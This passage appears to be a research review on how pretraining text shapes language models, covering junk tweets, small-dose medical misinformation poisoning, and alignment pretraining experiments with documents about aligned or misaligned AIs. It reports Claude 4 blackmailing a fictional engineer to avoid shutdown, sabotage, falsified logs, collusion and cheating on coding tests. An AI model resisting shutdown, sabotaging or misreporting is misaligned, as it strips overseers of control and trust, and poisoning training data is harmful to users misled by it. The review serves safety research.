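| Difference between the tweets | Science | Long documents | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | −10.0 | −16.9 | +28.6 |
| Popularity only | −16.6 | −13.7 | +6.4 |

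The effect of popularity is puzzling, because a tweet's text doesn't include its number of likes. Popular tweets must differ in some other way, perhaps in subject, tone or the kind of people who write them, and the experiment doesn't identify which. Xing and colleagues checked whether popular tweets use a narrower range of words and found that this couldn't explain the decline.

The experiment also used only 1.22 million tokens of text, and Olmo 3's pretraining corpus is nearly five million times as large. The "100%" in the table refers only to the tweets added in this last stage of training, so the results don't show what a corpus with a few per cent of social media would do. They are more relevant to developers who update a finished model with recent posts.

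### False text in small doses

Medical misinformation may affect a model at even lower shares of a corpus. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study by Alber and colleagues, who simulated an attack on a model's training data by adding medical misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training set. Harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same.

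A dose this small could work because a model's answer depends mostly on what the corpus contains about the subject. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens, or 2,000 pages of 500 tokens each. If the corpus has only 3,000 accurate pages about a drug, and all 2,000 false pages are about that drug, 40% of the pages about it are false. Ordinary mistakes are less concentrated, so the result is better evidence of what a deliberate attacker can achieve than of the effect of careless health pages.

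The effect of false text also depends on how predictable it is. In another experiment, Krestnikov varied the method for choosing the wrong answer to each mathematics problem in the corpus. When models of 418 million parameters or more could learn the method, their preference for the correct solution fell from about five points above chance to about seven below.

Testers may miss a planted claim if they rely on benchmark scores, which did not change in the medical study, or even if they ask the model about the claim directly. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, compared models trained on false documents with models trained on matched truthful ones. They first asked the models about the facts directly, then had them use the facts in a card game about capital cities. On some facts, the models trained on false documents passed the direct question, but their choice of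 card still shifted towards the false answer.

Tian and Rizoiu also used a real case, misleading Facebook posts about arson arrests during the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. Models trained on the posts said people had been arrested for arson even when they no longer gave the posts' inflated number. The researchers then varied the number and the wording separately. Models learned the false story from the misleading wording even when the training text gave the accurate number, 24. A filter that checks only figures would therefore miss this kind of misinformation.

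### How the effects compare

The studies use different scales, so their numbers can't show which kind of text is worst. But their designs do affect how confidently each result can be attributed to the property that interested the researchers:

| Text | Control | What else differed |
|---|---|---|
| Grokipedia articles (Elbouanani and colleagues) | Wikipedia articles on the same subjects | Authorship, style and sources |
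| Reactions based on a belief (Wu and colleagues) | Neutral replies to the same events | Emotional tone, which later analysis partly separated |
| 4chan posts (Li and colleagues) | The same clean text with nothing added | Platform, subject and amount of text |
| Short, popular tweets (Xing and colleagues) | Long, unpopular tweets | Perhaps subject and author |

Models trained on partisan or hostile text mostly became more like that text, at least before any correction. False text changed models' answers on its own subject but could leave general test scores unchanged. Junk tweets, by contrast, lowered scores on science questions and long-document tasks, which were unrelated to the tweets' content. A developer who monitors only one of these outcomes could miss the others, and would probably learn little about a model's politics from a general-knowledge benchmark.

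The first-person reactions are the strongest evidence for a persona, because one belief connected responses to events, explanations of those events and a reluctance to answer. The change in receptiveness after training on Grokipedia is weaker evidence, since new factual claims could also have produced it. Li and colleagues mainly measured toxicity, general knowledge and resistance to attack, which can't show whether their models also picked up 4chan's political opinions. The psychopathy scores are the least reliable evidence, though they may seem the clearest sign of a new character, because the control tweets had a large effect on them.

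The experiments also added the text at different stages of training. Li and colleagues mixed in 4chan text from the beginning of pretraining, whereas the partisan articles, the reactions and the tweets came after the main training, when a small amount of text may have a larger effect.

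## Experiments that vary what the training text says about AI

Text about AI is a special case because developers tell the Assistant that it is an AI. In the mixture formula, "AI system" would be one of the speaker types, and a model learns how that type behaves largely from what people have written about AI. If a corpus contained thousands of stories in which hospital robots harm their patients, a model could learn from other pages that cool water is right for a burn and still predict that an AI would recommend ice.

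People have written about AI in novels, news reports, research papers and forum jokes. The expert text may be no more reassuring than the rest. Safety researchers describe in detail how an AI might deceive its developers or resist being switched off, because they want to prevent it. Training on a careful paper about deception could teach a model to expect it from an AI, just as training on a bad film script could.

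Some training text describes misaligned AIs, which work against their developers' intentions, for example by lying to them or seeking power. A model trained on this text may behave the same way because it has learned to expect that of an AI. Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment, and Claude Opus 4's answer about paperclips may be a small example of it.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, suspect a more serious effect. In tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Its safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, without the tools it had in the test. Kutasov and colleagues think the model therefore treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI would in such a story, a pattern it most likely learned from science fiction. In a related sabotage test,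 Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. This fits their explanation, since post-training had mainly taught the model how Claude behaves. But they didn't train a model without the science fiction, so they can't say how much of the behaviour it caused.

### Four corpora that differ in what they say about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The researchers prepared four versions of the corpus:

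1. The unfiltered version kept whatever the web text already said about AI.
2. The filtered version left out most of it. A blocklist caught any document with a term such as "Skynet" or "OpenAI", and any that mentioned an intelligent machine along with a word like "dangerous". This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced with repeats of the remaining text.
3. The third version was the unfiltered corpus plus synthetic documents about misaligned AIs, which made up about 1% of the tokens.
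4. The fourth was the unfiltered corpus plus the same proportion of synthetic documents about aligned AIs.

The synthetic documents were written as research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots. In each one, an AI facing a dilemma chooses either a good or a bad action, and the text explains why the AI rejected the other.

Tice and colleagues tested the base models by telling them they were AIs and giving them 4,174 dilemmas, each with two possible actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the dilemmas from articles and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 from a textbook. The synthetic documents covered only the first group, so results on the second show whether the documents' effect spreads to dilemmas they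 didn't cover.

All four models then had the same post-training on 2.15 million conversations and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows the percentage of times they chose the misaligned action. The last two columns are for prompts that didn't describe the model.

| Corpus | Covered dilemmas, base model | New dilemmas, base model | Covered dilemmas, after post-training | New dilemmas, after post-training |
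|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 35 | 29 |
| AI text removed | 31 | 22 | 31 | 25 |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51 | 40 | 27 | 19 |
| Aligned AIs added | 9 | 6 | 13 | 10 |

The documents about aligned AIs had by far the largest effect, and it carried over fully to the new dilemmas. But the new dilemmas were fairly similar to the covered ones. The same model wrote both groups in the same format, and both deal with subjects such as deception and power-seeking.

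The evidence from the documents about misaligned AIs is weaker. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action 50% of the time. So would a model that always picked the first option, because the researchers presented every dilemma in both orders. The unfiltered model was already close to that, at 45%, and was also the most biased towards one position. The rise to 51% therefore doesn't show that the model came to prefer misaligned actions, and the rate didn't rise on the new dilemmas.

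The filtered model's result is also hard to interpret because the blocklist was deliberately broad. It removed a lot of ordinary technical writing about machine learning, as well as a podcast transcript that advertised a free networking course. The fall from 45% to 31% could come from the removal of alarming stories about AI, the removal of neutral text about it, or the repeated pages that replaced the removed text.

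The dilemmas also have an obvious right answer. As a check, Tice and colleagues gave them to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when the prompt asked it to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when the prompt asked what a misaligned AI would do. A model could therefore get a low score because it has learned which option developers prefer, even if it would act differently given the chance.

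### When bad examples lead to better behaviour

After post-training, the model trained on documents about misaligned AIs chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model (27% against 35%). With a prompt that described the model as "helpful, honest, and harmless", the rates were 21% and 34%. Under the self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, the model trained on those documents should have chosen the misaligned action more often.

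The result depends on when the model saw the documents. Tice and colleagues also trained versions that met them only in midtraining, or only in a short extra stage after it. The table gives the share of misaligned choices on the covered dilemmas, in per cent:

| Stage with added documents | Misaligned AIs, base model | Misaligned AIs, after post-training | Aligned AIs, base model | Aligned AIs, after post-training |
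|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| All of pretraining and midtraining | 51 | 27 | 9 | 13 |
| Midtraining only | 67 | 45 | 6 | 24 |
| After midtraining | 74 | 46 | 1 | 15 |

These late additions are the study's best evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment. The base models clearly preferred misaligned actions (67% and 74%), and after post-training they were about 10 points worse than the unfiltered model. The late versions were trained on only about half a billion tokens of the documents, compared with 5.5 billion for the version trained on them throughout, so a larger number of tokens does not explain their stronger effect.

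Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes that behaviour easier for post-training to target, as in the experiments that mixed 4chan posts into pretraining. That can't be the whole explanation, because the model's rate of misaligned choices fell sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, before post-training began. The share of documents about misaligned AIs hadn't changed, and the researchers found no obvious mistake in their setup that would account for the drop.

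The result could also be partly due to chance. The team trained one model per corpus, and its error bars cover only differences between prompts, so nobody knows how much two models trained on the same corpus would differ. Each model took about 20,000 GPU-hours to train and cost roughly $35,000. No other team appears to have repeated the experiment from scratch.

The documents seem to have taught the models how an AI should act in a certain kind of dilemma, but not a complete persona. A complete persona should have changed other traits as well, but the base models hardly differed on a questionnaire about the "Big Five" traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism. They differed somewhat in narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of these differences. Documents about aligned AIs also did not protect a model from emergent misalignment. After fine-tuning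 on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four models gave broadly misaligned answers, and no corpus was consistently better than the others.

The effects were fairly durable. When the researchers trained the finished assistants on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, the rates of misaligned choices generally stayed the same. The documents about aligned AIs also lowered the average score on seven tests of general ability by two to four points.

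### The same documents in a larger model

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. The researchers made three versions of a model that had finished ordinary pretraining. They trained one on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs (about 340 million tokens), one on the same number of documents about misaligned AIs, and one on neither.

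The researchers then trained all three versions to reason through problems in mathematics, coding and related subjects, using both examples and rewards for correct answers. They left out safety training because it could have hidden or distorted the effect of the documents.

As expected, of the three versions, the one trained on text about aligned AIs did best on the dilemmas written by Tice and colleagues, and the one trained on text about misaligned AIs did worst. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and even smaller on the textbook dilemmas. All three versions chose the aligned action much more often than the original models had.

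This order did not hold in seven chat-based tests, which included real ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception and a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail someone. The two versions trained on documents about AI scored about the same on five of the tests. The version trained on documents about aligned AIs did better on the blackmail test, but the version trained on documents about misaligned AIs did better on a test of concern for human well-being.

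Both versions scored at least as well as the one without such documents on all seven tests. OpenAI suggests that any text about alignment may make the subject more prominent to a model, however the AI in the text behaves. If so, later training could correct misbehaviour more efficiently. The researchers also raise the possibility that a model trained on thousands of these scenarios is better at recognising a test.

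The third set of tests gave the models tools and tasks, with opportunities to break rules secretly or cheat on impossible coding problems. The version trained on text about aligned AIs did best on the tests for falsifying logs and colluding with other agents, and worst on one that involved checking a long document. On average, the three versions didn't differ significantly.

### Why the results differ

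The two studies agree where they overlap. Both found that the documents affect choices in two-option dilemmas, and only OpenAI tested chats and agents, because the models in the original study were too weak for realistic agent tasks. The question is why the effect was smaller on the dilemmas in OpenAI's model and absent elsewhere. The studies differ in at least five ways:

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
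|---|---|---|
| Stage | Throughout training, in midtraining, or just after it | After pretraining |
| Dose | 5.5 billion tokens, or 0.5 billion for late additions | 0.34 billion tokens |
| Scale | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Later training | Conversations and pairs of answers, some about safety | Reasoning, with no safety training |
| Tests | Two-option dilemmas | The same dilemmas, chats and agent tasks |

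Differences between the tests are the best explanation for the missing effect on chats and agents. OpenAI gave all its tests to the same three models, so stage, dose, scale and later training were the same for the dilemmas as for the agent tasks, but the effect shrank as the tests became less like the documents. Those four factors could still matter indirectly, since a larger or earlier dose might have produced an effect that spread further.

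When the documents were added and how many were used look less important. The late additions in the original study contained only about one and a half times as many tokens as OpenAI's, and they had very large effects on base models. However, o4-mini's pretraining corpus was presumably much larger than 500 billion tokens, so the same documents would have made up a smaller share of it.

Other teams have found a wider effect in larger models, so scale alone doesn't rule one out. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on documents explaining how an AI should think about its own replacement, and then on conversations that followed the same principles. In the test, each model acted as a company's email agent and learned that it might be replaced. Misaligned actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other.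 Training on conversations with written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%.

That experiment also suggests a role for later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues found that neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the result of combining them. They illustrate the reason with two models trained on identical statements of preference, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. One model had first been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. The first model then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions.

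On this view, documents about AI mainly affect what a model concludes from later examples of good behaviour. OpenAI's training on mathematics and code contained few such examples, so the documents may have had little effect. The original study did include safety examples in post-training, but most dealt with dangerous requests from users and few with an AI's own ambitions.

Later training can also overwrite the documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter of fair rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens describing AIs that follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price favored the same crew. When the two later favored different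 crews, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

Replacing just 164 of those examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew reduced this to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. Questions about its values alone would not have revealed the change, and a two-option dilemma might similarly fail to show what an assistant does with real tools.

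Training with rewards also weakened the documents' effect. In a smaller model trained on examples, documents about the charter increased charter-following by 34%. When Baines and colleagues used rewards instead, without written reasoning, the difference from a control model was only 8%. OpenAI also used rewards, which may help explain its result. But Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave, lasted through reinforcement learning. They rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas OpenAI rewarded correct answers. The behaviour being rewarded may therefore matter more than the use of rewards itself.

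OpenAI's experiment also differed from the more successful ones in the content of its documents. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes weeks of failed attempts with Gemini 3 Flash before such documents helped on most tests of behaviour. Early versions of the model could list the desired traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team thinks it helped to explain how to weigh the traits against each other and to remove stock plots, such as a critic who suddenly realises that Gemini was right, but it didn't test these changes separately.

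The effect of documents about misbehaving AIs may also depend on how they explain the misbehaviour. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, wrote documents in which AIs misbehave only in a special mode. They trained a 120-billion-parameter model on the documents and then fine-tuned it on risky advice, with a prompt saying that the mode was on. With the mode off, the model gave misaligned responses 17% of the time on tests unrelated to the advice, compared with 41% for a model given the same prompts but not trained on the documents. The method did not work reliably on models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

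### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The easiest useful step would be to change only the tests. OpenAI could rewrite the original dilemmas as open conversations and as tasks with tools, and give them to its three existing models. If the models still came out in the expected order, the documents would have taught them about particular situations, and the other chat and agent tests would have failed to show this because they cover different situations. If the order disappeared, the models would have learned little more than how to answer dilemmas in the original format.

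Separating the other explanations requires training new models. A team could use three sets of documents, about aligned AIs, misaligned AIs and AIs that face no moral choice. The third set would show how much of the effect comes from training on any text about AI. The team could add each set either throughout pretraining or after it, in a small or a large dose, which would produce 12 base models. It could then post-train one copy of each on only mathematics and code, and another copy on those plus conversations about values, to make 24 assistants.

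The six base models with late additions could share a single pretraining run, so the team would need seven runs. At the original study's price of $35,000 each, these would cost about $245,000, plus the cost of the extra post-training. But agent tests need more capable models, and testing the effect of scale would mean repeating the whole design at a second model size. Training every model twice with different random seeds would double the total cost.

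### Expert and popular writing about AI

None of the main comparisons separates expert from popular writing. The blocklist removed research papers and robot films together, and the synthetic documents included both kinds of writing. The 14-point gap between the unfiltered and filtered models therefore can't show whether safety research or science fiction had more influence on the models' expectations.

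The closest comparison in the original study is between the synthetic documents and two collections of uplifting stories. One contained old novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which the hero has a steadfast AI companion. The other contained 28,872 stories about a virtuous being whose name was a newly invented token. Adding either collection in midtraining reduced misaligned choices much less than adding the synthetic documents did.

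This doesn't show that fiction is ineffective as training text, since the synthetic documents also included science fiction. Those documents closely matched the dilemmas in the test, whereas the stories mostly involved lower stakes and devoted much of their length to scenery, plot and other characters. Tice and colleagues suggest that a small model may not be able to generalise from a kind companion on a river to an AI that could escape its developers' control.

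Kutasov and colleagues had more success with stories. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fiction about AIs that act according to Claude's constitution, and it misbehaved significantly less in tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, even though the stories weren't about those situations. In a larger experiment, training on a mixture of such stories and documents about the constitution reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories often described the AI's reasons and state of mind, which may have helped, but Kutasov and colleagues say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well.

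A document's apparent authority may not matter much either. According to a comment on the LessWrong post *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, Slocum and colleagues found in 2025 that the reliability of a document's source made little or no difference to how well this kind of training worked. In the earlier experiments with random aliases, however, models learned somewhat more from sources that had proved reliable.

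A direct test would keep the AI's dilemma, decision and reasons the same and change only the kind of document that describes them. One model would be trained on research papers, another on film plots and a third on forum comments, with the same number of tokens for each. Tice and colleagues have released their synthetic documents, which already include papers, news articles and film plots, so another team could sort them by type and would have to write only the forum comments.

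## Checking what remains after post-training

Post-training can shrink or reverse a difference between base models, as it did in some of the experiments with documents about AI. Researchers who find a trait in a base model therefore have to measure it again after training on example conversations, after preference training (on pairs of better and worse answers) and after reinforcement learning. They should then measure it once more after further training on something harmless, such as cooking questions, because a trait that post-training only hid might come back.

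Suppose a base model recommends ice for burns 40% of the time, the finished assistant does so 2% of the time, and further training on the cooking questions raises the assistant's rate to 12%. The old habit may have returned, or the extra training may have made the model worse at medicine in general. If a control model whose corpus had no pages recommending ice also rises to 12% after the same later training, those pages aren't the cause. The tester should also use the same prompt formats at every stage. Base models are trained to continue text and assistants are trained to reply in a chat, so a change of format could look like an effect of training.

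### Persona vectors from the start of pretraining

In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed four traits (evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor) through most of these stages. They used 17 pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and copies of the assistant saved after each stage of post-training.

At each checkpoint they described a character called Alex who either had the trait or had its opposite, and the model continued a situation such as Alex finding a neighbour's wallet. GPT-4.1-mini scored the continuations, and the researchers kept those that were coherent and fitted the description. From these they computed a persona vector v, which they added to the model's activations h while it responded to new, neutral prompts:

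new h = h + c × μ × v / |v|

Here μ is the average size of the activations in the model being steered, so a given value of c steers every checkpoint by the same amount relative to its activations. The effect of steering is the rise in the trait score, which is measured out of 100.

The vectors worked from about 0.22% of the way through pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. Before that, the model couldn't write well enough to supply usable text, so the traits may have formed earlier. "Evil" levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, close to the earliest point the method could detect anything. Humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that malice is simple and common online while humour needs more skill with language, but they didn't count either kind of text in the corpus. In the final base model, steering raised the evil score from below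 2 by 7 to 22 points, depending on the form of the prompt.

Vectors from the base model also steered the finished assistant, though the same push changed its answers less. Training on example conversations weakened only the effect of the impoliteness vector. Most of the weakening happened during preference training, which reduced the effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors. Reinforcement learning reduced them only slightly more. These results don't measure how often the assistant is malicious when nobody steers it.

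The results were broadly similar in a second open model, Apertus-8B, whose earliest available checkpoint came 1.4% of the way through pretraining. Humour was easier to steer in Apertus, and post-training suppressed the traits less overall. Evil was an exception, because vectors from before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its assistant.

Steering shows that a direction can cause a trait, but not that the assistant ever moves in that direction without steering, or that one representation survived unchanged from early pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction. A push of 10 units along an early vector therefore moves the model 3 units along the final direction and about 9.5 units perpendicular to it. When the researchers extracted "evil" vectors separately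 from descriptions, dialogues and stories, the three had similarities below 0.5 with one another, yet each made the model more evil, so several different directions can apparently produce the same trait. These experiments also don't identify which pages the model learned the trait from.

### Drifting back towards pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour, which they call elasticity. They treat a model as a compression program with limited room, which serves large datasets better than small ones. According to their theorem, when a little new text disturbs the model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. Up to a constant factor,

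damage to post-training / damage to pretraining ≈ pretraining size / post-training size

For Olmo 3, with 5.9 trillion pretraining tokens and 45 billion post-training tokens, the ratio is about 130. This is at best a rough guide, because the theorem describes a model trained on all the text together. In practice, post-training comes last, and the experiments with documents about AI suggest that late text can have an outsized effect.

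To test the idea, Ji and colleagues split the training examples into three equal parts, trained Llama models on one part after another, and saved a copy after each. In all 27 comparisons, training a later copy to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than training the earlier copy to imitate the later one, though the gap was sometimes tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). But the later copy was once in the earlier copy's state, which might make it easier to return to that state regardless of what the pretraining corpus contained.

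They also trained two models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models trained on more positive or safe examples scored higher at first, but their scores then fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But the second round taught the opposite of the first, so a model could have written negative reviews simply because it had just learned to. The tests therefore don't show how a second round of harmless training would affect what a model learned in the first.

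Evidence is mixed on whether fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's safeguards. Ji and colleagues cite earlier findings that it can. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) proposes that the damage comes mainly from examples very different from what the aligned model would have written. If so, training on cooking answers in an unfamiliar style could do more damage than training on cooking answers the model might have given anyway.

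The subject of the later training also matters. *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) used midtraining to teach an 8-billion-parameter model compassion for animals. Later training on helpfulness significantly weakened this value, while training on code preserved it. Competition between related lessons explains this result better than the idea that any disturbance sends a model back towards pretraining, because then training on code should have weakened the value too. But the study tested only one base model and one midtraining corpus.

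### How rewards amplify part of the mixture

Reinforcement learning changes how often a model gives each answer, and developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the ideal result:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

A larger β means a weaker penalty. For example, one model might start by recommending water for burns 57% of the time and another 10%, with both recommending ice otherwise. If water earns a reward of 1, ice earns 0 and β is 3, the odds of "water" rise twentyfold in both models. The first model then recommends water 96% of the time and the second 69%, so they still differ even though both have changed a great deal.

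In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) examined this process in models they had pretrained from scratch, so they knew exactly what the corpus contained. The corpus combined mathematical documents with collections of worked solutions, two written in different styles of code and one mostly in prose. They then rewarded the models for correct answers to school mathematics questions. A model with 150 million parameters soon wrote almost entirely in the format of one collection, and its accuracy rose.

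The format that dominated after reinforcement learning wasn't always the most common one at the start or the best. One model initially gave 62% of its answers in the first code style and 28% in the second, but ended up using the second. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of the first style in the corpus, the base model's answers were split in similar proportions, but after reinforcement learning the model used the first style and was less accurate. A tester who measured only the base models would have missed this effect of the corpus. Model size also affected the final format, and models with a billion parameters tended to end up answering in prose. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model preserved some answers in another format.

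Rewards needn't eliminate every alternative. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had learned two ways of reasoning also learned to match the method to the problem. It used each method in about the same proportion as the problems it suited, whether the mix of problems was 50:50, 75:25 or 90:10. If personas behave in the same way, an assistant could keep a clinical persona for medical questions and a very different one for investment advice. However, both studies concern mathematical problems, and a format for solutions is much simpler than a persona's beliefs and traits.

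### Reward models with inherited values

Many post-training pipelines use a reward model to determine which answers are rewarded. Developers make one by training a pretrained language model to score answers, using pairs of answers that people or other models have compared. The reward model can therefore bring values from its own pretraining into the training of an assistant.

Christian and colleagues examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer. Reward models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and those built on Gemma to words about relationships, such as "friends". In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same comparisons, the Llama version ranked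 forms of "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version forms of "Love". The difference was of medium size, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43. (Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores.)

The same contrast appeared in the probabilities that the Llama and Gemma base models gave to these words. To see whether training could remove it, the researchers built new reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, using identical settings and data. The gap narrowed early in training and was largely gone after about 100,000 comparisons, but a similar gap between Qwen and the other two remained at that point. Another team's reward models still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method deliberately preserved more of the original model.

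The experiment shows that the starting model matters, but not which text made it different. Llama and Gemma differ in design as well as in training text. The new reward models also started from versions that had already been post-trained, which could have contributed to the gap. One-word answers are also a narrow test of values, although they let researchers check every possible reply.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, found a similar pattern with a different measure. They asked models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's bad cake, and estimated how much weight each model gave to honesty and to kindness. They compared eight combinations of starting model, preference data and training method. The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training, but the starting model seemed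 to matter more than the data or the method. These starting models had also already been post-trained as assistants, so their differences could come from that earlier training.

### Assistants as predictors of human behaviour

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, measured how far assistants had moved from their base models. They collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. Each transcript covered one person's whole session, and they tested how much probability a model gave to that person's actual responses.

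Base models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average gap (Cohen's d) was 0.11 for ordinary assistants and 0.14 for reasoning models. It grew with each generation of Qwen assistants, even as the base models improved: 0.02 for Qwen2, 0.04 for Qwen2.5, 0.13 for Qwen3 and 0.16 for Qwen3.5. According to The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, the average gap ranged from 0.06 in economic games to 0.18 in experiments on language.

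These effects are consistent but small, since researchers usually call even 0.2 small. They also don't show that post-training erased anything. An assistant that answers a trick question correctly will predict people's mistakes badly, even if it still represents those mistakes internally. Binz and colleagues considered whether assistants were only more certain of the same answers. That shouldn't have changed how often the assistants' most likely answers matched people's, but they matched less often than before. The loss isn't inevitable, because Centaur, a model trained further on such experiments, predicted behaviour in new tasks better than its base model (d = 0.28).

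Adding details such as the participant's age, nationality and education made almost no difference, even for base models. Under the mixture formula, knowing who is speaking should help somewhat, but the transcripts already contained the participant's earlier responses, which probably predict the next one better than age or nationality does.

### Which stage sets a model's opinions

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) traced the opinions of four Llama and Qwen models through post-training. They asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

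Training on example conversations quickly changed the opinions that models expressed. One small Llama trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, became 38 points more likely to answer neutrally about immigration, with most of the change coming in the first 9% of training. The same base model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic collection, became 15 points more likely to support immigration and hardly more likely to answer neutrally. Neither collection was meant to teach opinions, but 72.3% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

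Preference training on two popular datasets had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, although supportive answers about climate change rose by 20 points with one training method and 27 with another. The better and worse answers in these datasets usually take the same side and differ mainly in style. When they wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides, DPO, a method that trains directly on the pairs, raised support for immigration by 53 points. PPO, which first trains a reward model and penalises movement away from the starting model, left support about the same.

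Preference training strongly suppressed "evil" in Olmo but did little to change opinions here, perhaps because preference data contrasts harmful answers with harmless ones more often than it contrasts political positions. The studies also measured different things, since one pushed the model towards a trait and the other asked for its opinion.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar result for safety in 2026. They took pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, trained them on only the example conversations, and compared them with the released models. These versions behaved much like the released models on ethical dilemmas, harmful requests and opportunities to cheat at coding. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have added little to these behaviours. But the comparison didn't include the pretrained models themselves, so it can't show how much pretraining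 and the conversations each contributed. The team warns against applying the result to other model families.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how easily later training can remove a preference. They trained eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B on survey answers with different shares of Democratic and Republican opinions. On questions where the parties disagree, the copies took the Democratic side from 0 to 99% of the time, depending on the copy.

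A second round of training on a roughly balanced mixture of example answers made every copy balanced, whatever its starting preference. DPO on balanced data left the copies close to their original preferences, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become balanced. In some training sequences that included reinforcement learning, no mixture could balance certain copies. Liu and colleagues had created these preferences in post-training, so the experiment doesn't show whether preferences from pretraining would be as easy to remove.

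### Reconciling the evidence

Much of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies make different comparisons. Binz and colleagues compare models with their own base versions and find changes, as do Bhatia and colleagues. Christian and colleagues give different starting models the same later training and find that differences between them remain. In the example of the two models that recommend water, each model improved greatly, but a gap of 27 points remained.

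The kind of later training explains more of what persists. Training on example conversations can quickly replace an opinion, whereas preference training and reinforcement learning usually start from the model's existing answers and make some of them more likely. Most of the evidence that traits persist comes from the latter two methods. A trait can also stop appearing in ordinary answers while the model keeps the ability to express it, which would explain why old persona vectors still steer a well-behaved assistant.

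Elasticity is harder to reconcile with the other results. If the size of the pretraining corpus determined a model's behaviour, a short round of example conversations would not shift its opinions so quickly, and further training on code would bring old behaviour back. The growing gap between Qwen's base models and its assistants isn't evidence against elasticity, because Binz and colleagues didn't train the assistants further. If Ji and colleagues are right, the newest assistants, which have moved furthest from their base models, should also move back towards them fastest when trained further.

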